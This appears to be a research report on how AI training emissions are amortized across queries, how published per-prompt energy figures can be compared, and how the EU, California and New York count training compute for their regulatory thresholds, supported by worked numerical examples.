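Two defensible reports on one model can differ by a factor of 60 or more. Product category rules for AI training could close this gap by fixing the boundary, the unit and the method of amortization for every developer. Training methods are changing quickly, and a rule written when pretraining dominated might have handled reinforcement learning and synthetic data badly. But that is mainly a reason to revise the rules often, rather than to delay writing them. Just requiring developers to list what they counted as training would remove much of the confusion, and it wouldn't depend on any forecast.

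Lifetime volume is harder to report because developers treat it as commercially sensitive. Their concern is reasonable, since anyone who knows how many tokens a model served can multiply by the price to estimate its revenue, then compare that with the likely cost of running it. The argument is weaker for rough figures, because companies already advertise their traffic when it is high. Google's figure of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute covers many models, but it gives competitors a fair idea of the scale.

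Under the compromise in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, the developer publishes only a training charge per million tokens. This keeps the volume secret, but nobody outside the company can check the charge. Suppose the hypothetical model's queries average 2,250 tokens, so that it serves 27 trillion tokens in its lifetime. Its 2,400 tonnes of training emissions then come to 0.089 kg per million tokens. If the developer counted only the final run, the charge would be 0.030 kg. If it also forecast twice the actual use, the charge would be 0.015 kg, a sixth of the full amount. If it bought enough wind certificates, the market-based charge would be zero.

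The framework's default values also affect who discloses. When a provider publishes no figure, customers use 0.1 kg per million tokens for a large cloud provider and 0.5 kg for an unknown one. A small developer whose true figure is 2 kg would make its product look worse by publishing it, because customers would then use a value four times the default. Higher defaults would reduce this problem, but they would overstate the emissions of customers whose providers publish nothing.

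Category rules could avoid the secrecy problem by prescribing a standard lifetime volume, much as ICCT assumes 240,000 km for every car it compares. If every developer divided its training emissions by 100 trillion tokens, none would have to disclose its traffic. But the hypothetical model's charge would then be 0.024 kg, and its customers would together report only 27% of its training emissions. Customers of a model that served 10^15 tokens would together report ten times its actual training emissions. A standard volume therefore works for comparing how much training went into different models, but not for customers' inventories.

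For inventories, the developer could publish the training charge and state what it includes, while an independent auditor checks the training total and the forecast volume in confidence. The framework lists outside assurance as optional. That may be acceptable for operating energy, because researchers can at least test similar open models. But if a training charge is published without its total or volume, an audit is the only real check while the model is in service, so this compromise should be accepted only with an audit.

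Secrecy also matters less once a model has retired. If the developer published the actual volume a year later, along with the training total, anyone could check whether the emissions assigned to customers had added up to that total. The hypothetical model's customers would have accounted for all 2,400 tonnes at 0.089 kg per million tokens, but only about 400 tonnes at 0.015 kg.

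## Comparing the efficiency of models

Some developers publish a figure per answer but not the numbers needed to calculate a full footprint. Buyers and journalists compare these figures as if they measured the same thing.

### Google's prompt and Mistral's answer

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, report that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025 and caused 0.03 grams of CO2e. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives 1.14 grams for an answer from Le Chat, the company's assistant. That is about 35 times Google's figure before rounding, but much of the gap may have nothing to do with efficiency:

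| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median prompt, length not stated | 400-token answer |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not published |
| Emissions | 0.03 g, market-based | 1.14 g, location-based |
| Cooling and hardware manufacture | Included | Included |
| Idle machines | Included | Not stated |
| Training | Excluded | Excluded, with a separate total |

Neither per-answer figure includes training. Elsworth and colleagues leave it to future work, and Mistral describes its 1.14 grams as the "marginal" impact of an answer.

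Google's market-based figure uses an emissions rate of 94 grams per kWh. At its location-based rate of 345 grams, the prompt would cause 0.09 grams of emissions, and Mistral's answer would cause about 12 times as much instead of 35 times. Because Mistral doesn't publish its energy use per answer, outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from its local grids.

Google's median is also unusual. Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, rank the models, and take the average of the one that serves the middle prompt. Suppose a small model answered 60% of prompts at 0.24 Wh and a large one answered the rest at 5 Wh. The median would be 0.24 Wh, but the mean would be 2.1 Wh. Multiplying Google's figure by its total traffic could therefore give far too little energy. (The narrower figure of 0.10 Wh covers only the active chips in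 the most efficient tenth of data centres. Across all of them, the chips use 0.14 Wh.)

Besides its figure of 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent per answer, Mistral reports a total of 20,400 tonnes, which it calls the footprint of training Large 2 "after 18 months of usage". The wording doesn't make clear whether the total also includes use. Nor do the dates, since the total runs to January 2025, only six months after Mistral released Large 2. If all 20,400 tonnes came from training, emissions from use would equal them after about 18 billion answers. If some came from use, adding 1.14 grams per answer would count those emissions twice.

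Secondary sources also disagree about how much Google improved. In the year to May 2025, the median prompt's energy use fell 33-fold, its emissions from electricity 47-fold and its total emissions 44-fold. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* mistakenly gives 47-fold as the fall in energy. Emissions from electricity fell more than energy use because Google's emissions per kWh also fell, from 135 to 94 grams, a factor of 1.44 (33 × 1.44 is about 47). Total emissions fell a little less than emissions from electricity because emissions from hardware fell only 36-fold.

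The 33-fold fall implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh a year earlier. Elsworth and colleagues attribute most of the fall to better models, but the median would also drop if Google switched typical prompts from a large model to a small one. The median can therefore fall quickly even if new models in general aren't becoming more efficient. Sustainable AI Group, which estimates the energy use of closed models from tests on open ones, reported in September 2026 that leading models' energy use had no meaningful relationship with their release dates.

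### How defensible choices multiply

Adding training would make such figures more complete but harder to compare. Bashir and colleagues estimate that the results can differ by a factor of 5 depending on the boundary, 6 to 25 depending on the unit, and 2 depending on the service life, and these factors multiply.

Suppose a model answers 2.5 billion requests a day at an average of 0.24 Wh. Two analysts calculate the training charge for a short request that takes a sixth of the average chip time:

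| | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training counted | Final run, 45,000 MWh | Whole project, 225,000 MWh |
| Service life | 25 months | 13 months |
| Training per average request | 0.024 Wh | 0.23 Wh |
| Unit | Chip time | Requests |
| Training for the short request | 0.004 Wh | 0.23 Wh |

The training charges differ by a factor of 58. But the short request also uses about 0.04 Wh in operation, so the total footprints, 0.044 and 0.27 Wh, differ only by a factor of six. If the model answered only 100 million requests a day, the totals would be 0.14 and 5.7 Wh, which differ by a factor of 41.

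If the units differed 25-fold, the training charges would differ by a factor of about 240. But the 25-fold difference is between types of task, so a factor of about 60 is better supported for two reports on the same model.

Operating figures can also vary widely depending on how they are measured. Elsworth and colleagues note that two ways of measuring Llama 3.1 70B gave about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kWh, or 1.7 and 0.28 Wh per prompt. If one model were measured the first way and another the second, two equally efficient models could appear to differ sixfold.

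### When more training pays off

Suppose model A takes less compute to train and model B takes less to run. After N tokens, their totals are T_A + c_A N and T_B + c_B N, where T is the training compute and c is the compute per token served. The totals are equal when

$$N = \frac{T_B - T_A}{c_A - c_B}$$

If model B takes more compute to train than model A but less to run, B has the lower total only beyond a certain volume of use. If one model takes less compute both to train and to run, it has the lower total at every volume.

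Let A be a dense model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and B one with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion, and assume for now that they are equally good. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training and 2 for use, A takes 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP to train and B takes 7.20 × 10^23. Each token then takes 140 billion FLOP with A and 16 billion with B, so

$$N = \frac{1.32 \times 10^{23}}{1.24 \times 10^{11}} \approx 1.06 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

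| Tokens served | Total for A (10^23 FLOP) | Total for B (10^23 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 trillion | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 1.06 trillion | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 trillion | 19.9 | 8.8 |
| 100 trillion | 145.9 | 23.2 |

At 500 tokens per request, 1.06 trillion tokens is about 2.1 billion requests, less than a day of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. Training a small model for longer is therefore worthwhile for a popular service, but a research model may never serve that many tokens.

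B overtakes A long before 45 trillion tokens, the point at which B's use matches its own training compute. In energy, B may overtake A even sooner. If each FLOP takes three times as much energy in use as in training, roughly as in the OLMo 2 7B example, the threshold drops to 0.35 trillion tokens. Counting development raises the compute threshold, to about 6 trillion tokens if both projects had Olmo 3's multiplier of 5.6.

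The formula is for deciding which model to train. If both models already exist, the compute for training them has already been used, and running B takes less compute from the first token.

Real models usually differ in quality and in the length of their answers. Suppose A's answers pass a test 90% of the time and B's pass 60% of the time, and users retry until one passes. B then needs 1.5 times as many tokens per success as A, which raises the threshold only to 1.14 trillion tokens. But retrying works only if the user can recognise a wrong answer and B can produce a right one, so B is never the better choice for a task it can't do, however much it is used.

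Reasoning can have a larger effect, because a small model may need to write far more to match a large one:

| Tokens B needs for each token A needs | Volume at which B overtakes A (A's tokens) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 trillion |
| 2 | 1.2 trillion |
| 5 | 2.2 trillion |
| 8 | 11 trillion |
| 8.75 or more | Never |

If B needed about 14 times as many tokens as A, in line with Bahi's energy figures for reasoning and chat answers, A would have the lower total at every volume.

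Sustainable AI Group reports that the choice of model can change energy use more than 30-fold "for the same task". But its *CLEER Dashboard* compares models on identical token counts, so the results mostly exclude differences in how much each model tends to write.

### Rewards for popularity and for hidden training

Amortizing training energy over queries makes popular models look more efficient. Suppose two developers build identical models that each take 6,000 MWh to train and 0.3 Wh to answer a query. One answers 12 billion queries and the other 120 billion, so their footprints, including training, are 0.80 and 0.35 Wh per query. The second appears more than twice as efficient only because it answers more queries.

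A developer could even lower its reported energy per query by generating answers that users didn't request. If the first developer put automatic answers above search results and doubled its model's queries to 24 billion, the footprint would fall from 0.80 to 0.55 Wh per query, although total energy would rise from 9,600 to 13,200 MWh.

A model's popularity matters when a developer is deciding whether to train it, because the energy spent on training yields few answers if few people use the model. But when comparing how efficiently two models are engineered, it is fairer to assume that both will give the same number of answers over their lifetimes, and to repeat the comparison for several such numbers.

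Leaving out training gives developers a different incentive, to use more energy in training so that the published operating figure falls. Suppose the first developer could use another 3,000 MWh of training to reduce operating energy from 0.3 to 0.2 Wh per query. This would save energy overall only after 30 billion queries. With 12 billion, total energy would rise from 9,600 to 11,400 MWh, while the published operating figure would fall by a third. Fernandez and colleagues make the general point that measuring only one stage misses how an efficiency gain there affects the resources used in another.

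Google's 33-fold reduction could include some of this effect. Elsworth and colleagues list distillation among its causes, and their figure excludes the energy used to train the large teacher models and to run them when training smaller ones. At Google's scale, the extra training may well have quickly saved more energy than it used. If it saved even 0.5 Wh per prompt, a billion prompts a day would take 90 days to offset 45,000 MWh of training. But we can't tell from the published figure whether this happened.

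Popular comparison tools differ on whether to count training. AI Energy Score, a star rating for models, covers only inference. Hugging Face explains that methods for calculating training energy are fairly well understood, but that checking the result often means trusting the developer's data. Scope3's calculator adds a share of training and fine-tuning to every inference. A small model with a long training run could therefore do well on AI Energy Score but badly in Scope3's calculator.

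Mistral proposes reporting training and the marginal impact of inference separately, which would reveal any shift in impacts from one to the other. It also suggests an optional third indicator, inference as a share of life-cycle impacts, to check that training isn't "wasted". This indicator is easy to misread because inefficient inference also raises it. For the model with 12 billion queries, doubling the operating energy per query would raise it from 37.5% to 55%.

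### AI against human work

Tomlinson, Black and colleagues conclude in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (2024) that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less CO2e per page of text than a human writer. For ChatGPT, they divide 552 tonnes of training emissions by 300 million queries, assuming the developer retrains the model every month. This gives 1.84 grams per query, and operation brings the total to 2.2 grams by adding 0.38. For the human, they use a US resident's whole annual footprint of 15 tonnes, or 1.7 kg per hour. At 300 words an hour, a 250-word page comes to about 1,400 grams for a US resident and 180 grams for a resident of India.

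These numbers give a ratio of about 640 for ChatGPT and the US writer, but the paper reports 1,100. The same numbers would give roughly the paper's ratios if each query produced 1.7 pages.

Amortized training makes up 84% of the AI figure, while the human figure includes no upbringing or schooling. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that they had to limit what they counted, and give the car driven by the writer's English teacher as an example of what they left out. Spreading the emissions from 20 years of childhood, at 15 tonnes a year, over 80,000 hours of later work would add 3.1 kg to the page, more than tripling the human figure. But children aren't raised only to work, so assigning all of those emissions to work would be hard to defend.

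Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised the same mismatch in February 2026. Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying it is "always unfair" to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a human uses to answer one query, because training a human takes "like 20 years of life". According to Fortune (2026), he proposed comparing the two only after training, and added that the human side also depends on the evolution of everyone who ever lived. Comparing both sides after training is consistent, but it covers only operation. Developers train models because they expect people to use them, whereas people would grow up and go to school even if there were no demand for written pages. Human history also belongs on both sides of the comparison, since language models learn from text that people wrote.

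*Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) leaves out training for both the AI and the human, although its generous allowance for the AI's hardware could cover some of the AI's training. It also counts only electricity-related emissions for the human. Writing a 500-word page causes 15 grams of emissions with Llama-3-70B and 800 grams with a US writer, a ratio of 53. The ratio for energy is 44 in the United States and only 3.4 in India. The paper's headline range for the United States is 40 to 150, but the 150 is a ratio of financial costs.

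Both studies count the environmental impact of the writer's home life as part of the impact of writing a page. In the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*, Stefan Pauliuk objects that holiday travel and home heating shouldn't be attributed to writing. He adds that a user may generate several AI drafts for each page kept, and that the AI and human pages may not be equally good. Ren and colleagues respond to objections like the first by arguing that an employer rents part of a person's life and pays a salary that supports all of it.

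That is a reasonable argument for sharing out existing emissions, but it doesn't show that using AI reduces them, because a writer who hands a page to ChatGPT still eats and heats a home. The most obvious direct saving is the computer's electricity. Tomlinson and colleagues estimate that powering a laptop emits 27 grams per page. On their figures, a single AI draft still emits less, by a factor of about 12 rather than 640, but about a dozen drafts would emit as much as the laptop.

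The ratio also depends on whether the user's time is counted. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate that typing a query and waiting for the answer takes about a minute, which adds 30 grams by their method, but they leave those 30 grams out of the ratio. Including them reduces the US ratio from 640 to about 43. If the user also spent ten minutes checking the page, the ratio would drop to between 4 and 5.

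Studies of programming have reached the opposite result. Jahangirova, Mousavi and Zie (2025) compared manual and AI-assisted programming on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and found that the AI-assisted work had the larger footprint. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) cites earlier research by its author that found a roughly tenfold difference. It also notes that current tools are poor at estimating training emissions and spreading them over queries. These studies don't refute the results for writing, which is a different task, but they are good evidence against a general ratio between the footprints of AI and human work.

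The result also depends on what the AI replaces. Tomlinson told UC Irvine (2023), "If you compare it to a word processor, it's a train wreck." He considers a human collaborator the right comparison. That comparison is fair if the AI writes the page, but not if it only corrects the spelling.

### A checklist for published comparisons

1. **Function.** Check that both options do the same job to the same standard. Count retries, discarded drafts and the user's time if they differ.
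2. **Unit.** Look for the length of the request and answer, including hidden reasoning, and check whether the figure is a mean or a median.
3. **Training.** Check whether it is in both figures, in neither or in only one. If it is in only one, remove it or estimate the other.
4. **Training boundary.** See whether experiments, synthetic data and teacher models count on both sides.
5. **Volume.** Recalculate both footprints at the same lifetime volume, then at a tenth of it and at ten times as much. If the ranking changes, the comparison is valid only for a stated range of use.
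6. **Operating boundary.** Look for idle machines, cooling and the number of requests each chip handles at once.
7. **Electricity.** Compare energy first. Then compare emissions with either location-based or market-based rates on both sides.
8. **Date.** Compare figures from the same period, because Google's changed 33-fold in a year.
9. **Decision.** Use operating figures to choose between finished models for a small job, and full totals to decide which model to train. For a long contract, allow for future training as well.

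## Counting training compute for legal thresholds

Lawmakers also use training compute to decide which developers must follow extra safety rules. A model's total training compute is compared with a fixed threshold, so nobody has to forecast how much the model will be used or choose a unit of service. But developers still have to decide what counts as training, and for some models their decision determines whether the rules apply.

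### Why laws start with compute

Lawmakers care mainly about what a model can do, which developers can't test until they have at least partly trained it. Before a training run starts, however, developers know roughly how much compute it will take, because they have to reserve the chips.

California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, requires a yearly review of its definitions. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, reviewers must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check it. A definition based on compute does well on the first two points but less well on the third, because developers of leading models often keep their training details secret.

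The European Union's counting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines base their two thresholds on compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, but they also call it an "imperfect proxy" for capability.

The European Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer then has to meet the EU AI Act's documentation and copyright duties. There are exceptions for narrow models, such as one trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech.

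The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue to the Commission that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and its safety measures aren't enough. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

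The lower threshold is approximate. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, gives the draft's figure as 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10^23 after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which non-commercial researchers had trained, weren't representative. It describes 10^23 as typical for a model with a billion parameters, but among its final examples, a model with 600 million parameters is above the threshold and one with 3.8 billion is below it, because the smaller model trained on 36 trillion tokens and the larger on only 3.3 trillion.

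The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### What developers include and leave out

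For the 10^23 threshold, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they count cumulative training compute, which as a general rule means "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

The annex then lists particular cases. Most resemble a choice that life-cycle analysts also have to make:

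| Compute | Counts toward 10^25? | Similar life-cycle rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other parameter updates | Yes | Ordinary production |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Counting factory scrap toward the goods sold |
| Training of parameters merged or reused from other models | Yes | Every user of a base model claims the whole |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | Treating recycled material as free |
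| Training a teacher for distillation | No | Cut-off rule |
| Training reward models | No | Leaving out capital goods |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No | Leaving out processes that don't make the product |
| Experiments that help only through "lessons learnt by humans" | No | Leaving out research and development |

A legal count can include shared work in full for every model that uses it, whereas a footprint has to divide it. If a developer generates one private dataset and trains five student models on it, each model's count includes all the compute used to generate the dataset. This makes sense for judging capability, because each student learned from all the data.

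In the Olmo 3 project, final runs took only 18% of the chip-hours, so a correct legal count, which excludes experiments, could leave out most of the project's compute. A developer therefore can't use its legal total to calculate a footprint, or its footprint total for the legal count.

The boundary between discarded data and failed experiments is unclear. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, but the compute for a failed data-generation experiment doesn't count if the developer discards the results. Suppose a developer generates ten large datasets by ten methods and trains on the best one. The count for synthetic data would differ tenfold depending on whether the developer describes the other nine as discarded samples or failed experiments. The guidelines include discarded samples because generating them was necessary for the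 selection, which suggests counting all ten datasets if the developer compared them to choose one.

If a developer merges two separately trained models that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP each by averaging their parameters, the result counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although averaging takes almost no compute. For two fine-tunes of one base model, the guidelines don't specify whether the base model's compute counts once or twice. Counting it once makes more sense, since the base was trained only once.

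In reinforcement learning, the answers that a model writes during training are private synthetic data, so generating them counts toward the threshold. Training the reward model that scores these answers doesn't count, but running it probably does under the general rule, because it isn't on the list of exclusions.

### Calculating the total

Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, gives a figure accurate to within 30%. The guidelines describe two. The hardware method is

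$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. The other method uses the formula for dense models from earlier sections:

$$C \approx 6PD$$

for P parameters and D training tokens. Repeated tokens count each time. One of the Commission's examples went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes D about 10 trillion.

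For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the second formula gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The hardware method gives about the same result if 8,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, run for 22 days at 40% of that peak.

U is the easiest term to get wrong. Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip is busy, which might be 95% even if the chip does arithmetic at 40% of its peak rate. Using 95% in the formula would give a total of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model would appear to exceed the threshold. Some training programs also save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. Developers have to leave this recomputation out of the legal total, even though it uses energy.

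One of the Commission's examples seems to have this kind of problem. It uses the hardware method for a language model with a billion parameters, assumes the chips achieved 50% of their peak, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the 6PD formula, that would take about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the highest token count given for any other language model on the list. The 50% is probably far too high, or the recorded chip-hours include other work. Either way, the error is likely to be well outside the 30% margin.

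The guidelines also give a weak warning about long inputs. The 6PD formula omits the computation that relates tokens to one another, and the guidelines allow this omission if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. A billion-parameter model would pass that test with an input of a billion tokens, so the test excludes practically nothing. The test would make more sense if it used the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) instead of the number of parameters.

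Because of the 30% margin, a developer could correctly report a total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP even if the true total is over the threshold. For most models, what the developer includes in the total matters much more than the margin.

Developers must make this estimate before the main pretraining run starts. If it is over 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the total to two significant figures and explaining how they calculated it. If it is under the threshold, they must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. The guidelines treat a developer's later updates as part of the same model, so releasing a new version based on the old parameters doesn't restart the count.

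### A student over the line

Suppose that a larger model, with a trillion parameters, wrote all 10 trillion tokens on which the invented model trained. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the teacher used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the text is private, the student's total is 2.6 × 10^25 and the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. Other ways of obtaining the same amount of text give very different totals:

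| Source of the 10 trillion training tokens | Data generation counted (10^25 FLOP) | Student's total (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Public text, written by people or models | 0 | 0.6 |
| Private text from the teacher | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| The same, after discarding half of what the teacher wrote | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Private text from a teacher that uses only 100 billion parameters per token | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With the original teacher, the student would stay below the threshold only if the teacher generated fewer than 2 trillion of the tokens and the developer discarded none of the teacher's output.

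The developer could also publish the teacher's text, which would apparently reduce the total from 2.6 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^24, even though the student would be identical. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. This is reasonable for text that a developer collected from other people's websites, but not for text it generated itself. It's unclear from the guidelines whether the developer would have to publish before training. Many developers wouldn't want to give such a dataset to competitors, but those willing to could avoid the presumption this way.

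If the teacher model belongs to another company, the student's developer may not know how many parameters the teacher has. Under the guidelines, the developer must still count the compute the teacher used to generate the text if that text is private, so it has to estimate a parameter count that the other company may treat as a trade secret.

A teacher can also supply its probabilities for each next token in a text, and the text itself might be public. The guidelines don't discuss this method separately. Running the teacher over 10 trillion tokens would again take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This compute contributes to the student's capabilities and isn't on the list of exclusions, so it probably counts under the general rule.

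### The dispute over distillation

Summaries of the guidelines disagree about whether the teacher's own training counts toward the student's total. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that the total for a distilled or quantized version (one whose parameters are stored in fewer bits) includes the compute of the original model. If the teacher trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and on this reading the student's total would be 1.46 × 10^26 FLOP.

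The guidelines say the opposite about distillation, listing "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" among the compute that developers need not include. The blog's reading does fit quantized models, because they reuse the original parameters, and the guidelines count the training behind reused parameters. It probably also fits a student that starts from some of the teacher's parameters. But for a student that starts from scratch, developers count only the compute used to train the student and, if the data is private, to run the teacher. This matches the cut-off rule for recycled materials. If the data is public, developers count even less than they would under that rule.

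Later changes don't seem to have affected this. In May 2026, the European Commission's web page for the guidelines still gave only the publication date of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July 2026, gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, but these look like mistakes. It describes the same 10^23 threshold and doesn't mention a new rule on distillation.

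A student may not always count as a separate model. The guidelines treat a company's further development of a model as part of the same model, and list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If the teacher already poses systemic risk, the Commission could argue that a student from the same company is a version of the teacher, regardless of the student's own compute.

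Keeping the teacher private doesn't necessarily exempt it either. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases. Under the guidelines, this can happen if the company uses the model internally for work essential to a product it sells.

### The one-third rule

The Act places duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is set there because a change of that size is expected to alter the model's abilities or risks significantly. According to the guidelines, few modifications currently reach it.

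The rule uses a fraction because modifying a large model takes more compute than modifying a small one in the same way. For a dense model, the number of parameters cancels out, so the fraction is the number of further training tokens divided by the number of original ones. If the invented model with 100 billion parameters was trained on public text, another company would exceed one third by training it on more than 3.3 trillion further tokens.

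Counting synthetic data can raise that threshold substantially. If the model trained on the teacher's private text, its total is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a third of that is 8.7 × 10^24. The other company could then train the model on 14 trillion tokens of public text, more than the original developer used, without becoming a provider.

If a company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP (3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. The second threshold can be very strict. For the invented model trained on public text, the company would become a provider after training it on 56 billion tokens instead of 3.3 trillion. The original developer can therefore make modification riskier for other companies by keeping its total secret.

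According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that becomes a provider in this way has to document the modification and its new training data, but not the whole model. If the original model poses systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of its own version.

The guidelines have no rule for a chain of modifications by different companies. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Company B then adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and company C adds another 2 × 10^24 to B's version. B's addition is 22% of the original model's compute. C's is 22% or 18%, depending on whether "the original model" means A's model or the version that C received. Neither B nor C passes one third, but the final model's training compute totals 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

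The compute used to train reused parameters counts toward a model's total, so that model is over the systemic-risk threshold. A's own model is under it, and neither B nor C becomes a provider under the one-third rule, so it is unclear who would have to notify the Commission. The same problem arises with B's version alone, because its total is already 1.1 × 10^25.

If B had done both rounds and they counted as a single modification, its share would be 44% and it would be the provider. The Commission could close this gap by counting the combined compute of all modifications since the last version that had a provider. Until it does, it can still decide that a company is a provider, because the one-third threshold is only indicative.

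### California and New York

Both American laws use a higher threshold and much shorter counting rules:

| | EU systemic-risk rules | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^25 floating-point operations | Over 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Same as California |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
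| Distillation | Excludes the teacher's training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Cost of training | No test | No test | No test |
| Revenue | No test | Over $500 million a year for the fuller duties | Same as California |

SB 53 covers a "frontier model", and it counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's amended RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same words. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York also requires the model to have some connection with the state and exempts accredited universities when they do academic research.

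Under SB 53, any company that trains a frontier model, whatever its revenue, must publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A new company with no revenue could therefore train an extremely capable model without having to publish such a plan.

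Neither law specifies whether the compute used to generate training data counts. The invented student is under 10^26 FLOP either way, but a larger one might not be. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If a trillion-parameter teacher generated those tokens, that took another 8 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.76 × 10^26. This larger student is a frontier model only if the compute used to generate its data counts. The phrase "trained using a quantity of computing power" could support either answer, though the list that follows it mentions only training runs and modifications of existing models.

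The first version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, had a rule for distillation. It covered models whose training compute cost over $100 million, and students distilled from them if the student's own compute cost over $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the trillion-parameter teacher from the EU example would have cost about $170 million to train, and the student about $8 million. The first version would therefore have covered both models, while the current law covers only the teacher.

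Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Descriptions of the law written before the amendments can therefore be out of date on cost and distillation.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also leave a gap for companies that build on each other's work. Both define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with the same amount. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but on the most natural reading neither company is a frontier developer, because neither passed the threshold itself.

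An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with fine-tuning more directly. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. This is close to the EU's threshold of one third of the original training compute if the original model used 10^26 operations. If the original used 10^27, the EU's threshold would rise to 3.3 × 10^26, while SB 1047's would have stayed the same. A fixed threshold is easier to apply because the fine-tuner doesn't need to know the original total, but as models grow, it covers changes that are smaller relative to the original training.

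The 10^26 threshold may also change. California's Department of Technology has to make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027.

### Experiments run by AI systems

The EU's exclusion for experiments assumes that people learn from the results. Increasingly, developers can have an AI system design an experiment, run it, read the results and change the training method. The guidelines don't say whether the compute for these experiments counts, so any answer is an interpretation.

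The exclusion covers compute that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Read literally, it doesn't cover compute that improves the model through lessons an AI system learned and applied. That compute would therefore count under the general rule, which includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

This could determine whether a model passes 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the invented model trained on public text, so that its total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and that its project had Olmo 3's development multiplier of 5.6. The experiments would then have taken about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If AI systems ran experiments that together used more than about a seventh of that compute, the model would pass 10^25 FLOP. The research agents' own inference would add much less. For example, an agent with a trillion parameters that read and wrote 100 billion tokens would use 2 × 10^23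 FLOP.

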